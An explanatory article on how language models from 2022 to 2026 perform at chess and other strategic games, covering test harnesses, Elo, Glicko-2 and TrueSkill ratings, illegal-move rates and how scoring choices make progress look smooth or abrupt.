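# Trends in the strategic game performance of language models, 2022 to 2026

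## The models, the games and the test set-up

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the model on a very large body of text until it predicts well what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. They do not build it for any particular game, but it can play games because most games' positions and moves can be written as text. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models in this way on chess, poker, Werewolf, negotiation games and long adventure games. By late 2026, their results cover models released from November 2022 onwards.

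Programmers have written chess engines, programs that only play chess, since the 1950s, and the best surpassed human players years ago. The newer game tests aim to measure how well a general-purpose model plans and adapts. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 announcement of a public games platform, makes the case for using games. A model's training text may contain the answers to an ordinary exam, and once several models score close to 100%, the exam no longer separates them. A game has no answer sheet, and it gets harder as the opponent gets better. This argument is weaker for well-known games such as chess, because models can learn from the many published games and opening lines.

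### How a model makes a move

A program called the harness shows the model the state of the game, takes its reply, checks the reply against the rules and carries out the move. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete exchange for one move, in which the model plays Black and White has just opened the game. The harness first tells the model that it is a professional chess player, that it is its turn and that it should reply with one of three commands. The model replies `get_current_board`, and the harness sends back a drawing of the board in chess symbols. The model replies `get_legal_moves` and receives a list in the notation that chess engines use, which gives the starting square followed by the destination square. The model then replies `make_move e7e5`, which moves the pawn in front of Black's king two squares forward. The harness finds the move legal, updates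 the board, replies "Move made, switching player" and gives White the turn.

If the model had chosen an illegal move, the harness would have reported the failure and sent the position again, this time in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which writes a chess position as one line of text. For example, `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/6P1/8/PPPPPP1P/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1` is the position after White opens by moving the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. Lowercase letters stand for black pieces and capitals for white ones. Slashes separate the rows and digits count empty squares, so `6P1` is a row with six empty squares, a white pawn and one more empty square. The `b` means it is Black's turn, and `KQkq` means both sides may still castle (a joint move of king and rook), which the drawn board doesn't show.

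Kolasani and colleagues give the model three attempts at a valid reply and ten exchanges per move. A model that exceeds either limit loses the game, and a game that reaches 100 moves a side is a draw. The harness opens a new conversation for each turn and passes on no record of earlier moves, so the model can continue a plan only if it can work it out again from the position. Kolasani and colleagues defend this by noting that chess engines can also choose a move from the position alone. They also left out the move history because, in early trials, it made the instructions so long that some models handled them worse.

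Other testers use different set-ups. chessbenchllm, an independent rating list for language models at chess, sends the model the FEN line, a board drawn in plain characters, all the moves so far, the opponent's last move and any working the model wrote earlier in the game. The model must answer with a single move. If that move is illegal, it gets one retry, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The 2025 chess contest on Google's platform used text input only, with "no tools, no move validation", according to a statement from the organisers reproduced on the chess news site Chessdom. Chess tests therefore set models at least three rather different tasks, so one model's scores on two lists may differ.

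The same loop works for games very different from chess. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write it in a few lines of code in *TextArena*. The program looks up whose turn it is and what that player can see, passes this text to the model, feeds the reply back into the game as an action, and repeats until the game is over. In BabyAI, a small world of rooms, keys and doors, a typical observation is the sentence "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward". The model also gets a list of valid actions with a short explanation of each, such as "north: move north", according to *BALROG*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI.

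Some harnesses give the model substantial help as well as refereeing the game. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean code that people wrap around a model to keep it from making forbidden moves, and they have a model write that code instead. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test on a long solo board game in which the model can look up cards, read a map, call a route-finding tool and keep a folder of notes. It needs the notes because in many playthroughs the text grows longer than the model can take in at once. For most models, the system condenses the running text when it reaches 250,000 tokens, and details that the model has not written down may be lost.

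### Chat models, reasoning models and reasoning effort

The oldest models in the record are completion models and chat models. A completion model continues whatever text it receives, so a tester can give it the start of a game record and read the next move from its output. A chat model, such as the one in ChatGPT, is trained further to reply in conversation. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the last completion model that OpenAI still offered. Nearly all the other models from 2022 to 2024 were chat models, including GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024). These models answer almost immediately. In Kolasani and colleagues' games, GPT-4 wrote about 8 tokens per move, little more than the command itself.

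OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December, began another line of models, known as reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Developers train these models to write out long working before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Users see a reply in two parts, a section of "thinking" and then the answer. Kolasani and colleagues sort models by the developer's own label because developers disclose their training methods unevenly. This rule is workable but loose, since two models labelled "reasoning" may have had quite different training.

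Many current models let the user set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Some developers add "minimal", "xhigh" or "max", or let the user turn reasoning off. The setting governs how much computation the model uses while it answers (inference-time compute), as opposed to during training. Kolasani and colleagues measured this in chess for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model of 2025, and found that it used about 680 tokens per move at low effort, 2,160 at medium and 5,700 at high. The labels are a poor guide for comparing different models, since the larger o3 used about 1,930 tokens per move at low effort, nearly as many as o4-mini at medium.

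Testers can use the reasoning setting to vary how long a model reasons without changing the model itself. A November 2026 copy of the chessbenchllm table lists GPT-5.5 as five separate players, from "no thinking" to "xhigh", each with its own rating.

### Generations and scale

People in the field use "generation" loosely to mean the models a developer releases under one version number. For example, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) compares the "Gemini 2.5 generation" with Gemini 3, Google's next set of models.

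A generation usually includes models of several sizes. For instance, a model table by Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano as the smallest version of the flagship that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers also revise models without renaming them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August and November 2024. The cleanest comparison over time follows a release series, which is one developer's successive models on the same test under the same conditions. A new release may still differ from the last in its training text, training method, size and usual length of reasoning, and the score alone is not enough to tell which of these differences caused an improvement.

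Scale means the number of parameters in a model (the internal values that training adjusts), the amount of text it was trained on, and the computation used to train it. Developers who publish their models for download usually state the number of parameters, often in the model's name. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 8 billion, and Qwen2.5-72B has about 72 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom publish the size of their leading models, and names like "mini" and "nano" only rank models by size within one family. Epoch AI plots EBR-bench scores against training computation, but only for models with a published estimate. Claims about scale at the frontier therefore have less evidence behind them than claims about reasoning effort, where testers can count the tokens.

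### What different games demand

Chess is a game of full information, in which both players see everything that bears on the result. In poker, each player holds private cards, and the deal adds luck, so a good decision can lose money. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to find them through discussion and votes while the werewolves pretend to be villagers. Kelly says that poker and Werewolf were added to a platform that had started with chess because they involve hidden information, and decisions outside games are seldom based on complete information.

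The number of players also changes the task. In a solo puzzle or adventure game, the model has to deal with the rules and chance but not with an opponent. With one opponent, it can gain by predicting what that opponent will do. With several, it may also have to win allies and keep track of votes. Guertler and colleagues list 16 single-player, 47 two-player and 11 multi-player games in TextArena, a collection that ranges from Sudoku and Minesweeper to games of bluffing and persuasion.

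Whether a game requires talking is separate from how many players it has. Chess and two-player poker can be played with only moves or bets. Werewolf and negotiation games are played by talking, so a model has to decide what to say and judge whether other players' statements are true.

The games also differ in length. A chess game takes tens of decisions from each side. In the BALROG games, according to Epoch AI, an attempt runs from dozens of steps in BabyAI to potentially thousands in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player descends level by level while managing weapons, food and health. One playthrough of the Earthborne Rangers segment in EBR-bench takes an experienced human two to four hours, and the model plays the segment ten times. Long games require memory in a way that a single chess position does not, and an early mistake has more time to do damage.

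### The main tests

Testers choose opponents according to what they want to know. Kolasani and colleagues start with a player that picks legal moves at random, to check whether a model can finish a game at all. Models that pass then play Komodo Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. In chessbenchllm, models play both each other and anchors, which are opponents of fixed, known strength. The anchors include the Maia engines, which imitate human players at particular levels.

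Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google announced in August 2025, lets the models play one another. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), an article on Chess.com, describes its opening event as a three-day knockout among eight models. The knockout was staged for spectators, whereas the ranking is based on matches between every pair of models. Google announced more than a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers' later statement on Chessdom gives more than forty. TextArena also allows human opponents and lists them together on its leaderboard as one player, "Humanity".

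| Test | Start | Games | Opponent | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | November 2024 | Six solo environments, from BabyAI to NetHack | None; the model plays against the game | Progression score, 0 to 100% |
| TextArena | April 2025 | 74 text games for one, two or more players | Other models and humans | TrueSkill rating |
| Kaggle Game Arena | August 2025; poker and Werewolf from February 2026 | Chess, poker, Werewolf | Other models | Leaderboard for each game, with an Elo-like rating for chess |
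| LLM Chess | Paper of December 2025 | Chess | Random mover, then the Komodo Dragon engine | Win/loss percentage, then Elo rating |
| Independent chess rating list (chessbenchllm) | By December 2025 | Chess | Other models and fixed anchors | Glicko-2 rating |
| EBR-bench | July 2026 | Earthborne Rangers, a solo board game | None; the model plays against the game | Share of 21 objectives, better of the last two playthroughs |

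Elo, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill estimate playing strength from wins and losses, whereas a progression score records how far a player got. Testers can use either kind of score to compare a developer's successive releases, or to compare one model at increasing levels of reasoning effort. These comparisons can show whether new releases and longer thinking bring steady gains or a few large steps with stalls and reversals between them. If the gains are steady, this year's play is a fair guide to next year's, but if they are uneven, a forecast from the last few points may be badly wrong.

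## What a game score measures

Testers mainly report a language model's play as a win rate against a fixed opponent, a rating, or a progression score. The same improvement can look gradual on one scale and abrupt on another.

The simplest measure is the win rate. Kolasani and colleagues count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then divide the total by the number of games. A model can raise this score against the same opponent without finding better moves. Against an opponent that moves at random, DeepSeek-R1 won 23.3% of its games and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o won 3.3%. GPT-4o still had the higher score, about 48% to 32%, because it drew nine games in ten, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games by failing to follow the instructions.

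A rating estimates playing strength from results against several opponents, adjusted for the strength of each. A model with a higher rating is expected to score better against the same opponents, even if its raw results are no better. On the independent chess rating list, in a copy dated 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning effort had 34 wins and 17 losses (67%), and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 11 wins, 6 losses and a draw (64%). Their ratings were 1963 and 2178, which implies that the newer model faced stronger opponents.

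A progression score is the share of a game's goals or stages that the player reached. *BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2024), which introduced the six-game test of that name, uses a fine-grained score of this kind. How much skill one point represents depends on how the designers divided up the game. In the Earthborne Rangers test, each of the 21 objectives adds 4.8 percentage points, whether it is easy or hard.

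### From results to ratings

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess in 1959. If a player has rating A and the opponent has rating B, the player's expected score E is

`E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))`

In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.64 with a lead of 100 points, 0.76 with a lead of 200 and 0.91 with a lead of 400.

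Kolasani and colleagues hold the chess engine's ratings fixed, whereas ordinary Elo lists adjust both players' ratings after each game. They then find the rating at which the model's expected scores add up to its actual score, and add 35 points to offset the slight disadvantage of always playing Black. They also calculate a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Each game contributes E × (1 − E) × (ln 10 / 400)² of information, where E is the model's expected score in that game, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Thirty games between equals give a standard error of about 63 points, or a 95% interval of roughly 124 points either way. The estimate is much less precise when the match is lopsided. Thirty games in which the model's expected score is 97% give a standard error of about 186 points.

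The main weakness of Elo's system is that it treats every rating as equally precise, according to *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000). Glicko-2 gives each player a rating, a rating deviation and a volatility. The rating deviation measures the uncertainty in the rating, and a player with a large deviation usually has a large rating change after a result (Glickman, *Glicko-Boost*). The volatility measures how erratic a player's results are. Lichess, the chess site whose scale the independent list follows, gives the usual 95% interval, which extends two rating deviations on either side of the rating.

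Glickman added the volatility because people can improve suddenly. A released model does not learn between games, so the deviation is more useful on a list of models. In the November copy, a chat version of GPT-5 had played 361 games and had a deviation of 45. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort had played one game and lost it. Its rating was 2101, with a deviation of 241 and a 95% interval of 1627 to 2574.

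Elo and Glicko-2 both compare players in pairs, which doesn't suit a team game like Werewolf. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a system for Microsoft's online games that handles teams and any number of players. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. In any one game, a player performs somewhat above or below their skill, and players finish in order of performance. Two performances within a small margin of each other count as a draw, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. Guertler and colleagues start every model in TextArena at a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, the values Microsoft used.

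Microsoft's service displayed the mean minus three standard deviations, so newcomers started at 0 and only players with well-established skill reached the top. If a player's mean stays at 25 while the deviation falls from 8.3 to 2, the displayed score rises from 0 to 19 even though the player has not improved. Herbrich and colleagues also found that games of chance produced a much narrower spread of skill than games of skill. The same improvement in decisions should therefore raise a player's rating less at poker, where luck decides more of the results, than at chess.

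### One step worked through

The two Gemini ratings above differ by 215 points. By Elo's formula, the newer model should score about 0.78 against the older one. The deviations are 76 for Gemini 3 Pro and 105 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 76² + 105², or about 130 points.

The 95% interval for the gain then runs from −39 to 469 points. At the low end, the newer model would be slightly weaker than its predecessor, and at the high end it would score 94% in games between them. The estimate is 1.7 standard errors above zero, so a gain is more likely than not, but these games don't establish one.

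The result is quite different at medium effort, where the older model scored 623 and the newer one 2,037, a difference of 1,414 points with a standard error of about 93. A comparison between releases therefore has to hold reasoning effort constant, and its result may not apply at other effort levels.

### Anchors and closed pools

When an Elo list updates after a game, the winner gains as many points as the loser gives up, so the sum of the two ratings stays the same. If every model on a list improves by the same amount, their expected scores against each other do not change, and neither do their ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction either. Ratings from a closed pool, in which the models play only one another, can therefore show the models' order and the gaps between them but not whether the whole field has improved.

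Ratings in a pool can also drift for reasons unrelated to skill. Herbrich and colleagues found that the overall distribution of ratings on Microsoft's service fell below its starting point when new players consistently lost their first few games. The effect disappeared when the service matched players more closely.

Guertler and colleagues prefer relative measures because a contest between models has "no clear upper limit". This is a good argument if the aim is to rank models, but tracking progress over several years requires a fixed reference point, which relative measures lack. TextArena's collective human player only partly provides one, since different people play under that name and its rating changes with their results.

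Anchors solve the problem because their strength does not change. Besides the Maia engines, the independent chess list uses a random mover and a stronger engine called Eubos, and never updates their ratings. Eubos searches ahead, so its strength depends on its thinking time, which the list sets at 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. An old language model can serve a similar purpose if its developer keeps offering it unchanged.

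### Floors and ceilings

A fixed opponent is useful only while the model sometimes wins and sometimes loses. The *LLM Chess* project began in 2024 with an opponent that plays random moves, and most models of that time "could barely compete", according to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*. Even in the later paper, Kolasani and colleagues found more than ten models with a score of 0%. Some of these were presumably better than others, but the test could not separate them.

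By 2025 the strongest models had reached the maximum score on the same test. OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won all 30 of its games, so a stronger model could not have scored higher. Converting the result to an Elo rating doesn't help, because a perfect record fits any sufficiently high rating. The leaderboard therefore leaves the rating blank for a player that has won or lost every game. The independent list includes a rating in such cases. In November, four players that had each played one to five games and lost them all had the same rating, −48, with a deviation of 303.

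In September 2025, Saplin noted in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that the project had responded by adding the Komodo Dragon engine, which has 25 skill levels. Kolasani and colleagues rate the lowest at about 250 Elo on Chess.com's scale and add 125 points per level. At low effort, o3 scored 71.9% against level 5 (750 Elo) but only 3.0% against level 10 (1375 Elo), so its strength lies between the two.

o3's rating, calculated from all its games, was 758, which fits these results only roughly. After subtracting 35 points for playing Black, the formula predicts a score of about 46% against level 5, but o3 scored 72%. The spacing of the engine's levels may be inaccurate. Timeouts and other failures, which counted as losses in the engine games, may also have lowered o3's results against weaker levels.

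Scoring individual moves can reveal progress that wins and losses miss. Kolasani and colleagues use the Stockfish engine to evaluate each position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), then convert the result into a chance of winning. A one-pawn lead converts to about 59%. They call a move a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least 30 percentage points. A model could lose every game and still show a falling blunder rate. The numbers depend on Stockfish's settings.

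### Why rating lists disagree

*ChessBench* (2026) is a polemic about the weakness of language models at chess. Anthropic's model Claude wrote it using figures from another chess list's website, so its ratings are second-hand. They differ greatly from those on the independent list.

| Player | ChessBench, July 2026 | Independent list, November 2026 | LLM Chess, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 2037 (medium), 2178 (high) | – |
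| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 378 to 523 with reasoning on | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | 1889 (medium) | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 (high) | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | 2018 (medium) | – |
| o3 | – | 1334 | 758 (low) |
| Random mover | – | 400 | −122 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the anchors. LLM Chess ties its ratings to Chess.com, while the independent list uses the Lichess scale, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns that ratings from different player pools are not comparable. The independent list assigns the random mover 400, the lowest rating that Lichess allows, whereas Kolasani and colleagues measured it at −122 in games against the weakest Dragon levels. o3 is rated 880 points above the random mover in LLM Chess and 934 points above it on the independent list, so measuring from the random mover reduces the disagreement over o3 from 576 points to 54. The match is probably this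 close partly by chance, since o3's deviation on the independent list is 130 and its reasoning effort there may differ.

GPT-5.5 is 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on ChessBench and more than 1,500 points behind it on the independent list. A shift of the whole scale cannot explain this difference, because it would move both models' ratings by the same amount. The rating formulas are also unlikely to explain it. When Herbrich and colleagues tested their rating system on head-to-head games of Halo 2, it predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time, compared with 33.2% for Elo.

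Penalties for illegal moves may account for some of the gap. On the independent list, 99.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves at medium effort were legal at the first attempt. If its errors were independent of one another, it would try at least one illegal move in about 18% of games lasting 40 moves. If an illegal move lost the game immediately, the model could score at most 82%, equivalent to a lead of about 260 Elo points over its opponents. With one retry per move, as on the independent list, it would forfeit about one game in a thousand.

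*ChessBench* describes games that end in a forfeit after an illegal move. Its "coherence" score multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81, close to what the calculation above would give. Forfeits could therefore account for much of its low rating there, but the size of the effect is unknown because the text doesn't describe the rating list's anchors or opponents.

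GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this explanation. Its coherence on ChessBench is 0.89, but on the independent list at most 98% of its first attempts were legal, which would mean at least one illegal attempt in more than half of all 40-move games. It seems to perform better with one harness than with the other. Kolasani and colleagues found a large harness effect in o4-mini at low effort. Its score against the random mover rose from 73.3% to 96.7% when the harness supplied the board and the legal moves directly instead of on request. That is a rise of about 410 Elo points, although each score comes from only 30 games.

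The opponents also differ, with LLM Chess using one engine at several levels and the independent list mixing engines with other language models. The maker of the independent list expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. A rating of 1149 or 2178 therefore reflects one set of conditions, and only differences within a list can show progress.

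### When a change of scale looks like a jump

Even within one list, the shape of a curve depends on the scale. The table below shows an invented series of seven releases, each 200 Elo points stronger than the last, playing one fixed opponent.

| Release | Rating relative to opponent | Expected score | Reaches a pass mark of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −600 | 3% | No |
| 2 | −400 | 9% | No |
| 3 | −200 | 24% | No |
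| 4 | 0 | 50% | No |
| 5 | +200 | 76% | Yes |
| 6 | +400 | 91% | Yes |
| 7 | +600 | 97% | Yes |

The rating rises in a straight line. The expected score rises slowly at first, gains 26 percentage points twice in the middle and then levels off. With a pass mark, the same progress appears as a single jump at release 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a test records only whether a model's underlying score exceeds a threshold, the recorded result can change sharply even though the underlying score changes smoothly. The book adds that averaging over easy and hard tasks can have a similar effect, because a decline on the easy ones may hide early progress on the hard ones.

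This is part of a wider dispute over "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric and that continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and by the squared error of its probabilities. All three scores improved only after the model's error at predicting its training text fell below a certain level, so continuous metrics did not remove the turning point on these exams.

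*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, covers work by Sun and Wang, who examined one set of 1,186 models and another of 4,569 on twelve benchmarks in all. None of the benchmarks had the classic sharp transition. The survey also reports that a single training run can jump from failure to success while the probability of such a jump rises smoothly with scale, which may reconcile the two sides. All this evidence comes from exam-style tests, so it doesn't settle what happens in games, but it is a reason to check any sudden rise in a win rate against a rating or a move-by-move measure before treating it as a real jump in ability.

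### Steady and uneven series

A step is the change in score from one release to the next in a release series, with the test, the harness and the reasoning effort held constant. A series is steady if most of its steps are positive and of similar size within their errors. It is uneven if a few steps account for most of the gain, or if some steps are negative by more than about two standard errors of the difference.

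By this standard, many small changes on a rating list are too uncertain to classify. Two models that each have a deviation of 45, about the lowest for any model on the independent chess list, must differ by about 125 points for the step between them to be clear. With deviations of 105, they must differ by about 290. Chance can also make steady progress look uneven, so a series with large errors cannot be classified, even if its graph shows sharp jumps. If each release were truly 100 points stronger than the last and the standard error of each step were 130, more than one step in five would appear as a decline.

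Some graphs remove all evidence of unevenness. *LLM Chess Ratings Over Time*, the independent list's chart, draws a line through the strongest model released up to each date. This line cannot fall, so it does not show weaker successors, and it can switch from one developer to another when a new model takes the lead. Using the best result from several effort settings for each release causes a related problem. The highest of several uncertain ratings tends to be too high, and a release listed at five settings has more chances of a lucky result than a release listed at one.

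## Keeping to the rules and finishing the game

A language model can lose a chess game by playing bad moves or because the harness rejects its replies. To stay in the game, it has to reply in the required format and choose a legal move. If the set-up shows only the earlier moves, the model must also work out the current position. A model can do all of this without being able to tell which moves are good.

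*The Weight of Silence* (2026) compares one chess-trained model at four stages of training and shows that its moves became legal more often, with little change in how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move. After the model had only imitated example answers, 38% of its moves were legal. The best later version, which learned from rewards and reasoned in internal values instead of written text, reached 61%. The match with Stockfish stayed at 9–10% at every stage.

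Models can also differ in skill while following the rules about equally well. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 22.9%, although their illegal-move rates were fairly close (12.7% and 16.3%). A win rate depends on both abilities, so an improvement in either could raise it.

### Games against a random mover

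In the first stage of LLM Chess, Kolasani and colleagues had each model play 30 games as Black against the random mover. The model could ask for a list of legal moves, so it could play a whole legal game by copying from that list. The table gives the average results of the 44 models that scored above zero.

| Result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
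| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Both groups lost far more games through invalid replies than through checkmate. Another 35 models scored nothing and lost every game through invalid replies. They included Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B, which wrote about 8,000 tokens per move, so reasoning at length does not guarantee a valid reply.

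Invalid replies account for a little under a third of the gap in average score between the reasoning models and the others, assuming the interrupted games would have gone like the rest. The gap is 47.5 points over all games and about 34 points over finished games. The reasoning models won 60% of the games they finished, and the others won 2.5%.

Among the models without reasoning, nearly all the differences in score come from how well they keep to the rules. Qwen2.5-Max scored 48% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 3%, though neither won a game. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games, mostly by reaching the move limit, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lost 27 through invalid replies. Saplin found that when two random movers play each other, White wins only 10.5% of the games, so a model that draws nearly every game does about as well as a program with no chess skill. The Stockfish engine beat the random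 mover every time, in 32 moves on average.

Move quality differed too. GPT-4.1-mini, a model without reasoning, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 11.2% for o4-mini at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. o4-mini at medium effort chose Stockfish's preferred move 19.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Models broke the rules of the test more often by sending unusable replies than by choosing illegal chess moves. Across a larger set of models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 123 unusable replies and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Typically, a model wrote a long commentary in which the harness could find no command. Other models used up their ten exchanges, often by repeatedly asking for the board and the legal moves. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by running out of exchanges. Some models chose an illegal move after receiving the list of legal ones.

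A further experiment suggests that invalid replies made some models score below their real playing skill. Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini propose replies, and a chat model from the GPT-4.1 family combined the proposals into one answer. DeepSeek-R1 alone had scored 32.3% against the random mover, but the combination scored 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.9% to 78.9%. In both cases every game ran to its natural end. GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8% by itself, so the extra strength probably came from the reasoning models. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* now plots skill and reliability on separate axes, using a win rate that ignores losses from invalid replies for the first and the share of the maximum game length completed for the second.

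The highest rating that Kolasani and colleagues calculated against the Komodo Dragon engine was o3's 758 Elo at low effort, somewhat above the Chess.com average of 611. Even at this stage, some models had trouble finishing games. When o4-mini at high effort played the weakest engine level, 6 of its 33 games ended because it had not replied within ten minutes. Its reported score of 61.1% covers the other 27 games and would fall to 50% if the timeouts counted as losses. Against the next level, 4 of 6 games still timed out with an hour allowed per reply.

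### Changing what the harness supplies

Kolasani and colleagues also changed parts of the harness and repeated the games against the random mover. They used o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, a small reasoning model from xAI, both at low effort.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always shown | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both shown, only the move command left | 71.7% | 96.7% |
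| Board drawn in plain letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board as a FEN line | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| No list of legal moves (FEN board) | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves shown | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Model plays White | 78.3% | 83.3% |

The model o4-mini gained 23 points when it no longer had to ask for the board and the legal moves, and 22 points when a FEN line replaced the drawing in chess symbols. The second change made almost no difference to Grok 3 Mini. Such changes would hardly affect the play of a person who understood the game, so o4-mini's ability to use its chess knowledge was not robust.

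When Kolasani and colleagues removed the list of legal moves from the set-up with a FEN board, Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini from 95.0% to 86.7%. Grok 3 Mini clearly depended on the list, but the smaller drop for o4-mini could be chance, since each figure comes from 30 games. The test used FEN because the drawn board does not show castling rights. Comparing its results with those for the drawn board and list, 61.7% for Grok 3 Mini and 73.3% for o4-mini, would therefore mix the effect of removing the list with that of changing the board.

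Showing o4-mini the earlier moves barely changed its score against a random mover, but its blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 1.6%. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. The score reflects little of this improvement because a random mover seldom punishes a blunder.

### How small error rates add up

The independent chess rating list allows one retry after an illegal move. Suppose that each attempt is legal with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The model then fails at any given move with probability (1 − p)², and its chance of getting through 40 moves is

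`(1 − (1 − p)²)^40`

Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from December 2024, made a legal first attempt on 53.8% of its moves. At that rate, its estimated chance of finishing a game is less than 0.01%. Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) made a legal first attempt on 92.8% of its moves, which raises the estimated chance to about 81%. For Gemini 3 Pro at high effort (November 2025), the rate was 99.7%, and the estimated chance is over 99.9%.

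The chance of lasting 40 moves rises mostly within a narrow range of legal-move rates. It is 0.1% at a legal-move rate of 60%, 2% at 70%, 20% at 80% and 67% at 90%. A series of models that improved by ten points with each release would therefore seem to jump from almost never finishing a game to usually finishing one. If the harness allowed no retry, the jump would come at higher legal-move rates. A rate of 92.8% would then give a 5% chance of lasting 40 moves, and 99.7% would give 89%.

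The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's models, using rates from the independent list's copy of November 2026.

| Model | Released | Legal first attempts | Calculated chance of lasting 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 47.8% | Under 0.01% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 83.5% | 33% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 92.9% | 82% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
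| GPT-5.1 (high) | November 2025 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 97.2% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is an exception to this history. It dates from September 2023, but 99.6% of its first attempts at a move were legal. Carlini, a casual player who connected it to ordinary chess software, noticed early on that GPT-4 could not get through a game against him without a few illegal moves, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him. So a language model could follow the rules of chess well before reasoning models existed, at least when the task was to continue a written game record.

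The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a retry starts from the same position as the failed attempt, so a model that has misread the board will often misread it again. If half of all retries failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance of lasting 40 moves would fall from 81% to 23%, while Gemini 3 Pro's would still be about 94%.

Errors also become more common as a game leaves familiar openings. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* records Tadepalli's games against each of the major models, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 finished without making up something about the position. Tadepalli says that models usually make about 15 normal moves before they start to get the locations of pieces wrong. Claude 3 Opus made illegal moves on 46.4% of the 2024 puzzles but on only 14.6% of its first attempts on the independent list. Part of the gap is probably because puzzles skip the opening,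 though the prompts also differed. Early forfeits make this problem harder to see, because the model never reaches the later positions where it would have made more errors.

Some models may also repeat whole games. The independent list's log for 2 December 2025 includes three games in which Claude Sonnet 4 forfeited to Claude Opus 4.1, each after 11 moves. If these were the same game played three times, they count as one piece of evidence about Sonnet's error rate. Errors that cluster in this way leave other games free of errors, so a model may complete more games than the formula predicts. The formula describes the shape of the curve well but does not reliably predict how many games a particular model will complete.

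### Legal moves in late 2026

By November 2026, illegal moves were rare among the leading models on the independent list. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort made a legal first attempt 99.8% of the time, as did the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did so 98.7% of the time, though it had played only four games.

Among models that almost always make legal moves, the legal-move rate is a poor indicator of playing strength. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at high effort, each had a rate of 99.7%, but their ratings were 1072, 1430 and 2178.

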